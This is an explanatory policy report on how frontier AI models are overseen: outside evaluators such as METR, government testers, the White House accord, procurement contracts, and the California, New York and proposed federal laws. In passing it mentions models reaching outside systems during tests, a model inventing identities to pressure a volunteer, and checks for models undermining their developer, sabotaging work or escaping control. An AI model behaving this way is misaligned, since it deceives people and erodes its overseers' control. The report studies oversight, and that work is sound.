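Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures established over decades. METR's team has to keep up with internal reviews, incident reports and test results while designing its own tests, and Krell expects it to leave some things unreviewed.

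METR's investigation of research speed took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks. Six people working 48 weeks a year have 288 person-weeks, enough for about ten investigations of that size if they did nothing else. Ten is quite a lot for questions such as whether the monitoring works or whether the bioweapon filters are on, but far too few to examine every model, every safeguard and every exemption that Anthropic grants.

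AI can read the documents faster, but not yet reliably enough. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they said the agents had much worse judgement than people. One researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". If the agents also come from the company under investigation, the evaluator is relying on the product it is supposed to check.

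Krell would still rather have the six evaluators than none, and suggests that their number should grow with the models' capabilities. Others in the security industry were more enthusiastic, including John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who called the arrangement "exactly the type of oversight and transparency people have been asking for". A small team can accomplish a lot if it chooses what to examine, but much less if Anthropic can predict its choices, because unpredictable choices force the company to keep everything in order.

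### Do evaluators reach government deployments?

METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, including data from government agencies. If a benefits agency uses Claude on Anthropic's own servers, METR's staff are not allowed to read the agency's requests. The exclusion is sensible because people who apply for benefits have not agreed to let an outside nonprofit read their files.

The exclusion makes almost no difference for classified work, because Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts either and has nothing to show METR. To find out whether an office was profiling a city's residents with Claude, METR would need people with security clearances and permission, which Anthropic cannot grant, to read logs held by the Pentagon or Palantir.

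METR could presumably examine the Claude Gov models, because it can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, and Anthropic assessed the main Claude Gov model in February. METR could ask to repeat the audit that found the model too willing to help with misuse, or ask why nobody had tested the alignment of the other versions. The main announcements do not mention government models, so it is unclear whether METR intends to do this or whether Anthropic would agree. Legal privilege could also prevent METR from reading Anthropic's lawyers' advice on which projects its surveillance policy forbids, even if METR could read the policy itself.

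OpenAI should have more to show an evaluator, because it says it runs its own safeguards on the Pentagon's system and has staff with security clearances there. But its first round of assessments does not cover that system. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI during internal use, and Transluce will examine tests that OpenAI runs after training. OpenAI's claim that it can verify its limits on military use is as important to the public as anything Apollo will examine, and no outside evaluator is known to be checking it.

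An evaluator would not always need to read an agency's prompts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive for an auditor to see. It could report, for example, that an office had sent 40,000 requests in a month to match phone locations with home addresses, without naming anyone. That would give the evaluator reason to ask further questions, but the agency would first have to let the summary leave its network.

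## What can governments check for themselves?

A government can check a vendor's claims about what a model can do by trying the model on its own work and by using secret information in tests that no private evaluator may see. The US government does some of both, but developers take part in its main testing programmes voluntarily, officials publish few results, and hardly any of the tests determine whether an agency may buy. The clearest exception is a rule that civilian agencies must stop high-impact uses of AI that lack basic safeguards such as testing, though it does not cover national security systems.

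| Tester | What it tests | Stage | Access | Can a bad result stop a purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Dangerous abilities, such as hacking | Before and after release | Often a version with fewer safeguards or none | No |
| National Security Agency, under the June 2026 order | Hacking ability | Before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners | Not public | No known link to purchases |
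| Civilian agencies | Fitness for one high-impact use | Before and during use | Whatever the contract allows | It should stop that use, unless an official grants a waiver |
| Pentagon staff and cloud providers (for Claude) | Answers to realistic tasks | Before each new version goes into service | The finished model | Yes, the Pentagon can decline to install it |
| Pentagon's operational test office | Major systems in realistic conditions | Before full production | The whole system | It can hold up full production but has no veto |
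| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Before and after release | Whatever the developer agrees to | No |
| EU AI Office | Compliance and large-scale risks | Once the model is on the EU market | Documents, the model and, if necessary, source code | It can lead to a model's withdrawal from the market |

### What a buyer can learn alone

Suppose a benefits agency wants a model to flag fraudulent claims. It can run the model on thousands of old claims that investigators have already settled and count the mistakes. Say the model catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 3% of the honest ones. If the agency handles a million claims a year and 1% of them are fraudulent, the model will flag 9,000 fraudulent claims and 29,700 honest ones, so about three in four flagged claims will be honest. The vendor could not have learned this from its own tests, because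 that share depends on how common fraud is among the agency's claims.

Rare faults are much harder to find this way. In the test runs Anthropic reviewed, its models reached outside systems about once every 47,000 runs. An agency would need about 141,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that rare at least once.

The runs would also have to resemble real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the settings tested. This is harder with agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor points out in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made along the way.

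### The US testing centre

The government's main civilian tester of frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

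Developers frequently give the centre models with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers see capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A weapons scientist with a security clearance could therefore ask a model questions whose correct answers are secret, which METR or Apollo could not do.

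But the agreements are voluntary, and all NIST says about acting on the results is that they drive "voluntary product improvements". The announcement does not mention purchasing. If the centre found that a model gave novices real help with a chemical weapon, the developer could still release the model, and an agency unaware of the finding could buy it.

The centre is also small and unsettled. According to the Associated Press, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

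Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become more directly involved, with centre staff reporting informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. If the centre were better funded but its findings went through a political office first, it would be more useful to the government than to anyone else.

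### What the government publishes

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the centre. In a letter from his office (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited reports that the centre had to stop publishing its findings. He asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible", arguing that open results help other researchers and the companies themselves. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

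Governments can test some model capabilities themselves. On July 23, the American and British government AI institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The testers used ExploitBench, a set of tasks that require a model to build a complete, working attack on a known software vulnerability. They reported success rates with 95% confidence intervals, which show how much a score could vary by chance. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

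The comparison does not name the American models, so a US agency can learn from it that Kimi K3 is worse at hacking than the models it can buy at home, but can't use it to choose between Claude and ChatGPT. The score also measures ability rather than safety. A model that scores 76% would be useful to an agency looking for vulnerabilities in its own software, but the same score is a reason to worry about what a criminal could do with the model.

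An earlier report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, also covered a Chinese model and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Findings about competitors are useful, but a government buyer needs the same kind of report on its own suppliers. The centre has presumably written some, since it has tested unreleased American models. Developers reasonably want parts of them kept secret, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers, but that doesn't explain why the public can't see a summary.

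A chemistry test from October covers more suppliers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models on it. They were typically about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

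A buyer could use that last result, since it concerns how safeguards behave. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a similar approach at NIST, where a platform grades models in selected areas using exclusive data. But an agency that used DualChem to choose a supplier would be relying on a company with a conflict of interest, since Meta owns almost half of Scale.

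### Early access under the June order

President Trump's order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the NSA a large part in testing. The agency's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which could include companies that run power grids or banks. The public release may be much later.

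The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

Almost nothing more is known about how the framework works. The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An advocacy group sued for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering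 the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026)). The government first released 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. It later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement in the case (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

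In practice the government may be able to delay a release. Two weeks after the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's best models, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could regard such a request as voluntary. The think tank accepts that this action may have been legitimate, but objects mainly to a president making such decisions alone, in secret and without court review.

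OpenAI agreed to the request, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if the company had refused. The more important limit for a buyer is that the benchmark covers only hacking. A model's score on it doesn't show whether the model is fit to judge benefit claims or propose targets.

### What civilian agencies have to do

The rules that come closest to tying a test result to a decision are in two memos that the White House budget office issued on April 3, 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight summarises both for contractors. The first, M-25-21, covers the use of AI and defines a use as "high-impact" when the model's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's civil rights, safety, or access to housing or government services. For these uses, the agency must test the system and assess its likely impact before deployment, monitor it after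 deployment, and arrange human oversight and a way to fail safely. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop the use.

M-25-22, which covers purchasing, requires an agency to say in its request for bids whether it plans a high-impact use, and to provide for testing and monitoring during the contract. GSA's standard clause would add a right to test a model and suspend its use. Together these rules deal with whether a product is good enough for a particular job, which is what an agency can reasonably judge.

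Agencies can avoid the minimum requirements in two ways. One is a waiver of some or all of them from the agency's Chief AI Officer, who is also supposed to promote AI in the agency. Holland & Knight advises contractors to identify high-impact uses early so that they can ask for waivers of the more burdensome requirements.

The definition of high-impact use is also a problem. An agency that gives 20,000 employees access to a chatbot hasn't decided how each of them will use it. A caseworker who pastes in a claim and asks whether it looks suspicious may have started a high-impact use that nobody tested. She could also say, perhaps sincerely, that the model's answer was only one factor in her decision, not a principal basis for it. An agency can reduce this problem by checking what staff type into the chatbot, but an impact assessment of a planned system won't reveal it.

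M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. If the office that profiles a city's residents from their phone records belonged to a civilian agency, its use of AI would probably count as high-impact. But it is a counterintelligence office on a classified Pentagon network, so the memo almost certainly does not cover it.

### The Pentagon's own testers

One of the Pentagon's two kinds of testing is a trial of each new version of Claude before installation, which can keep that version out of service. But Hegseth's 30-day deadline for fielding new models leaves little time for this trial, and his waiver board could drop any test required only by Pentagon policy.

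In 1983 Congress created a more independent tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who checks whether major weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. By law, a major programme can't go into full production until the director has reported on its tests. The director has no veto, but a bad report gives Congress a reason to cut the programme's funding.

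In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He called much of its work redundant. The smaller office might still manage if other Pentagon testers do the work well, but they mostly answer to the commands that want the systems.

The office would not normally review GenAI.mil, because a chatbot subscription is not a major weapons programme. It could review a targeting system that contains a model, if that system is on its list. But testing a major system can take many months, and the vendor may replace the model two or three times before the report comes out, a problem the office does not have with missiles.

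The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which chose Scale AI to develop test methods, has answered to Emil Michael since August 2025.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute does much the same work as the American centre, with about eight times the funding. It tests models before and after release, with the developers' agreement. It cannot block a release or a purchase, but it publishes embarrassing results, including the test in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real volunteer.

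The British government also wants to use the products the institute tests. It signed memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 on using their models in public services and cooperating on safety research. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed them, also runs the institute. The memorandums are not binding and are not purchase contracts. But a minister who has announced a partnership with OpenAI would not welcome a finding that its newest model is unsafe, and the institute depends on OpenAI for early access to its models. The British institute is better funded than its American counterpart and has a milder form of the same conflict of interest.

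The EU has gone furthest in giving a public body powers that do not depend on the vendor's agreement. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request the source code or access through the ordinary programming interface. Depending on what it finds, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

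These powers do not cover the uses that led to the Pentagon dispute, because the AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are on the market or in use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The ordinary commercial Claude remains subject to the rules on general-purpose models even if a European army also uses it. If a defence ministry asked the vendor for a special version with weaker safeguards and fewer refusals, that version would probably be exempt, and the AI Office would have no authority over it.

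### The buyer as overseer

Governments, like vendors, have conflicts of interest when they assess AI models. The Pentagon wants the best models quickly and has fought a supplier over limits on their use. Parts of the same government decide whether the models are safe and can cause problems for the companies that sell them.

Michael's jobs show how close these roles can be. Besides negotiating with Anthropic and writing the risk memo against it, he is one of three vice chairs of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that agrees with the companies on deadlines for their safety commitments (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, whose agencies also use AI.

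The conflict of interest could make Michael lenient on a supplier whose model the Pentagon needs soon, or hard on one that refuses its contract terms. There is no public evidence that he has used his seat on the task force in either way. He also knows more than most officials about how the military uses these models, which is a good reason to include him. But a vendor negotiating with him knows that he has a say in how the White House treats its safety work, and may decide not to object to a contract clause for that reason.

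The NSA is in a similar position. According to press reports, it had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos by spring 2026, and it now sets the test for models like Mythos and decides which ones pass the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argues that one body should not both write the standard and apply it, because that leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments, while cleared agencies still make the final decision. These centres cannot take much outside work, so they don't rely on AI companies for money.

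The government's best reply is that a buyer has strong reasons to want a product that works and earns nothing from the sale. If a model invents a target or leaks a secret, the government's own people may die, and its officials have to explain why. When a vendor skips a month of testing, most of the harm from a failure falls on others, and the Pentagon would suffer much of it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the June presidential memorandum on national security AI also requires agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A buyer can also object to a vendor's limits on use and still care a great deal about safety, since a model that refuses unexpectedly is unreliable too.

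This reply is convincing for faults that hurt the user. The Pentagon has a strong reason to find out whether a model sabotages its work, and its tests for this probably deserve more trust than the vendor's. The reply is much less convincing for harm to people outside the government. A model that matches 99% of a city's phones to the right home addresses passes the buyer's test, but its accuracy makes the result worse for residents who did not want a profile. The benefits agency has a weaker version of the same problem, because most of the harm from its mistakes falls on the 29,700 honest people it flags.

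The research centres would help with only part of this. They don't depend on the vendors, but the Pentagon funds several of them, including Lincoln Laboratory. They could easily report that a model fails at its task, but it would be harder for them to report that the model does the task well and that their sponsor should not be doing that task.

Congress has separated such roles before. The Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, until critics persuaded Congress that it was too close to the industry it was supposed to regulate. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A similar split for AI would take the NSA's threshold decisions, and Michael's say over the vendors' safety commitments, away from the people who use the models. The split alone would not let the new body see what happens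 on a classified network. But the government holds the network's logs, and an inspector general or a congressional committee could ask to read them without the vendor's permission.

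## Should oversight rest on voluntary pledges, contracts or law?

Only a statute can bind every developer and punish those that break the rules, but California's AI safety law and the main federal bill do not cover lawful activity by the federal government. A contract can limit what an agency does with a model if the agency agrees. Voluntary pledges are the quickest to arrange but carry no penalty for breaking them.

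| | White House accord | Government contract | California and New York laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | The six companies that signed | The parties to the contract | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year |
| How soon it starts | First deadlines three months after signing | Whenever the parties agree | Three months after the governor signed in California, about a year in New York |
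| Who can read the rules | Anyone | Often only the parties | Anyone |
| What follows a breach | Nothing specified | Whatever the contract and procurement law provide | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| Limits on government use | None | Possible, if the agency agrees | None on lawful federal activity in California, and perhaps none in New York |

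### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls independently. An independent committee of the board will receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

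Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Supporters of this approach can argue that the companies know their own systems best and can change their controls as fast as their models change. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law later, so the companies could find out which checks work before Congress makes them compulsory. The administration had earlier considered a stronger option, an independent regulator modelled on the body that polices American stockbrokers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

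The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the White House task force. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The target for board committees is softer, since the companies "will aim" to have them meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

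These deadlines are short. xAI has no publicly known arrangement with an outside evaluator, so its parent, SpaceX, may have had only four weeks to find one. But each company can choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The accord calls for an "independent" auditor but does not define the word, so Anthropic could arguably name Faculty, whose parent company sells services built on Claude.

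The auditor also only has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. Anthropic intended to supply Claude Gov without real-time classifiers, so an auditor could find everything operating as intended even though the model lacked one of the company's main safeguards. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government.

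The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A law requiring the same standards would largely avoid that problem.

Voluntary pledges seem to work better for disclosure, which is a relatively small burden on a company, than for stopping something profitable. Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. But Anthropic's risk reports also began as a voluntary practice, and they have revealed failures that outsiders would probably not have found.

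The accord hardly covers government customers. It concerns how models behave, not whether an agency uses them to profile citizens. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, which host models for the government or build them into its systems, have not signed it.

### Buying on conditions

The argument for contracts is that the government can set conditions on what it buys without waiting for Congress. An agency could refuse to buy a model unless the vendor supplied its test results, let inspectors examine the safeguards, and reported serious incidents within a few days. The government is a large enough customer that vendors might adopt the same practices for all their customers.

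Contract terms can be written and changed quickly. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon AI contract. GSA drafted its clause for civilian agencies and revised it twice in about six months. OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on new surveillance wording within days of the first criticism. Contracts can also be more specific than most laws. OpenAI's, for example, mentioned commercially acquired personal data.

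A smaller example is America.gov, a website where the administration wants to offer federal services with an AI chatbot. Crowell & Moring advises bidders to prepare for the programme's requirement that contractors retain no data. This single purchasing condition will protect users' privacy across many services, but it may also leave investigators with few records if the chatbot gives harmful advice.

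Tillipman calls this way of making rules "regulation by contract" and thinks it is inadequate for surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. Unlike a statute, a contract binds only the companies and agencies that sign it. Legislators also debate statutes in public, and a statute usually lasts longer than a negotiated deal. OpenAI's surveillance amendment followed a public backlash, not a formal legal review, and the company's chief executive announced it on social media. Tillipman also notes that the administration is removing rules that no statute requires from the main procurement rulebook, which leaves more for negotiators to settle in each contract.

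Competition weakens contracts further. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." If one vendor insists on a limit, the agency can give the work to another. A law that imposed the limit on all vendors would prevent the agency from avoiding it by switching.

Tillipman's objection about secrecy applies less to GSA's clause, because outsiders could read and criticise the drafts. The clause also applies to many vendors at once. But a standard clause reflects what the buyer wants. The Pentagon used its purchasing power to remove limits on surveillance and weapons, and it could have used the same power to demand incident reports. Contracts are therefore a good way to get evidence that a model works, which every agency wants. They are poorly suited to protecting people whom an agency wants to monitor, partly because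 remedies for a breach often come too late to help them.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 was the first American law aimed at the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, issue reports on their models, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Shortly before it passed, the bill gave developers 15 days to report incidents (The Decoder, *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). Developers with less than $500 million in revenue have lighter duties. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

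New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it, and the final version on March 27, 2026. From January 1, 2027, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, file disclosures and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also has a new office in its financial regulator that could matter a lot, because it has broad power to write and enforce rules and could update some requirements without another act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI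 Developers*, 2026).

An agency that buys a model usually cannot enforce the company's safety framework, but under SB 53 California's attorney general can now act if the company breaks its own published rules. The weakness is that the company still writes those rules. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment almost eight weeks after the law took effect.

A company can also put its legal obligations in a different document from its better-known promises. Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on internal use of models. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei's defence is that the company needs the flexibility. OpenAI has a separate compliance document too. Separating the documents makes sense because a company that risks a fine for every ambitious promise will make fewer of them,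 but readers need to know which document the state can enforce.

SB 53 also has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An inspector might have found the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters within weeks, but it continued for about four months after SB 53 took effect.

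On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set rules for AI auditors in California. Their sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said industry could not "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). From January 1, 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register, and auditors can also apply for a voluntary state credential. They may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit where a financial interest would likely impair their objectivity. But neither law requires developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Illinois already requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. Nine days after signing the California laws, Newsom ordered officials to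 bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing credentialed auditors inside frontier companies.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. Politico revealed on October 16 that Anthropic had circulated a rival draft in Congress. The table compares the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with press and law-firm accounts of Anthropic's draft.

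| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a licence from the Commerce Department, which can revoke it | Register with the Commerce Department, without a licence |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators must show independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding | Developers may pay evaluators if the payment does not depend on the result |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
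| Danger required | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control |
| State laws | Overrides rules for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Overrides rules in the same areas and, critics say, states' power to suspend a model |

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator, which would report at least every six months. The evaluator would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for softer wording first. Officials could also challenge excessive redactions in the public version. A developer that broke these rules would face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

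Charlie Bullock, a LawAI researcher, considers Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He thinks that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least bothersome audit. But he credits the draft with some improvements, including better access to information and auditors who work at a company continuously. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects his comments and those of harsher critics.

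The two proposals differ most on who can block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order that lasts up to 45 days. Courts could not review the provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Anyone who deliberately defied an order would risk up to ten years in prison.

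Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval first. Calvin says the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer, and the government would have to show in detail that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. He thinks this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the emergency power hard to use, because the government could use it against Anthropic's models. It also has reason to distrust the executive branch, given Judge Lin's finding of retaliation and the June export controls. Bullock accepts that someone who cares about safety might want to limit an emergency power that a president could abuse. A reasonable compromise would let the commerce secretary stop a model for a few days and require a judge's approval to extend the order. Officials could then act quickly in an emergency but couldn't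 shut down a supplier they dislike for six weeks on their own.

Both proposals would override much of what the state laws require of developers. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Critics say Anthropic's draft bill is not strong enough to meet that condition. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would rewrite the section on state law to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. In the same statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he defended a single national standard for disclosure and incident reports. Amodei says that Anthropic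 argued for a stronger SB 53 than California passed, and that in June, when few others did, he publicly backed a federal power to block models.

Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). A House bill would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban superintelligent AI (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). By mid-October, Congress had not passed an AI law.

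### Would these laws reach government use?

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, and both definitions exclude "lawful activity of the Federal Government". California legislators added this exemption by amendment, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York aligned some of its key definitions with California's, so its law may contain the same exemption.

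Surveillance would fall outside these laws even without the exemption. If the Pentagon office used a model to profile every resident of a city, it could violate the privacy of a million people without killing anyone or destroying property. Weapons are a harder case because both definitions cover a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder if a person did it. The exemption removes lawful military strikes but not unlawful ones. The government would usually decide first whether a strike was lawful, as it does under an "any lawful use" contract.

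Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would still learn more about the models it buys. A developer that supplied a new or substantially modified model under security restrictions could delay publishing its safety report, but would have to send it to the Commerce Department by the time the customer got access. That would be a change for OpenAI, Google and xAI, which do not appear to have published assessments of the classified versions of their models. Anthropic might argue that light extra training does not make Claude Gov a substantially modified version of its commercial model.

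The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This might have prevented the June export controls, depending on the Commerce Department's reasons for them. It would probably not have prevented the Pentagon from excluding Anthropic, since the Pentagon based that decision on supply chain risk.

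Under the FRONTIER Act, states would keep control over AI that their own agencies buy and use. Even if the Act replaced SB 53, California could still ban its police from using an AI model to profile residents.

Congress would most likely legislate on military AI through the annual defence policy bill. In April 2026, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reported that Congress was far from agreeing on safeguards, although advocates saw growing interest. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wanted more transparency about vendors' dealings with the Pentagon and better testing before deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress verify AI systems thoroughly before contracts are awarded. It also proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, to give human operators time to think before approving an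 attack.

A five-second minimum would still let an officer approve 720 targets an hour. It would prevent the most mechanical approvals, but it would not show whether the officer had examined the evidence. Its advantage over "appropriate human judgment" is that an inspector could check compliance from a computer log.

### What the disagreement depends on

People who prefer pledges or contracts doubt that legislation can keep up with AI. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, agrees that fixed rules won't work. But he supports the FRONTIER Act because it would leave testing methods to competing evaluators and let the government revoke the licences of bad ones (Fathom (2026)).

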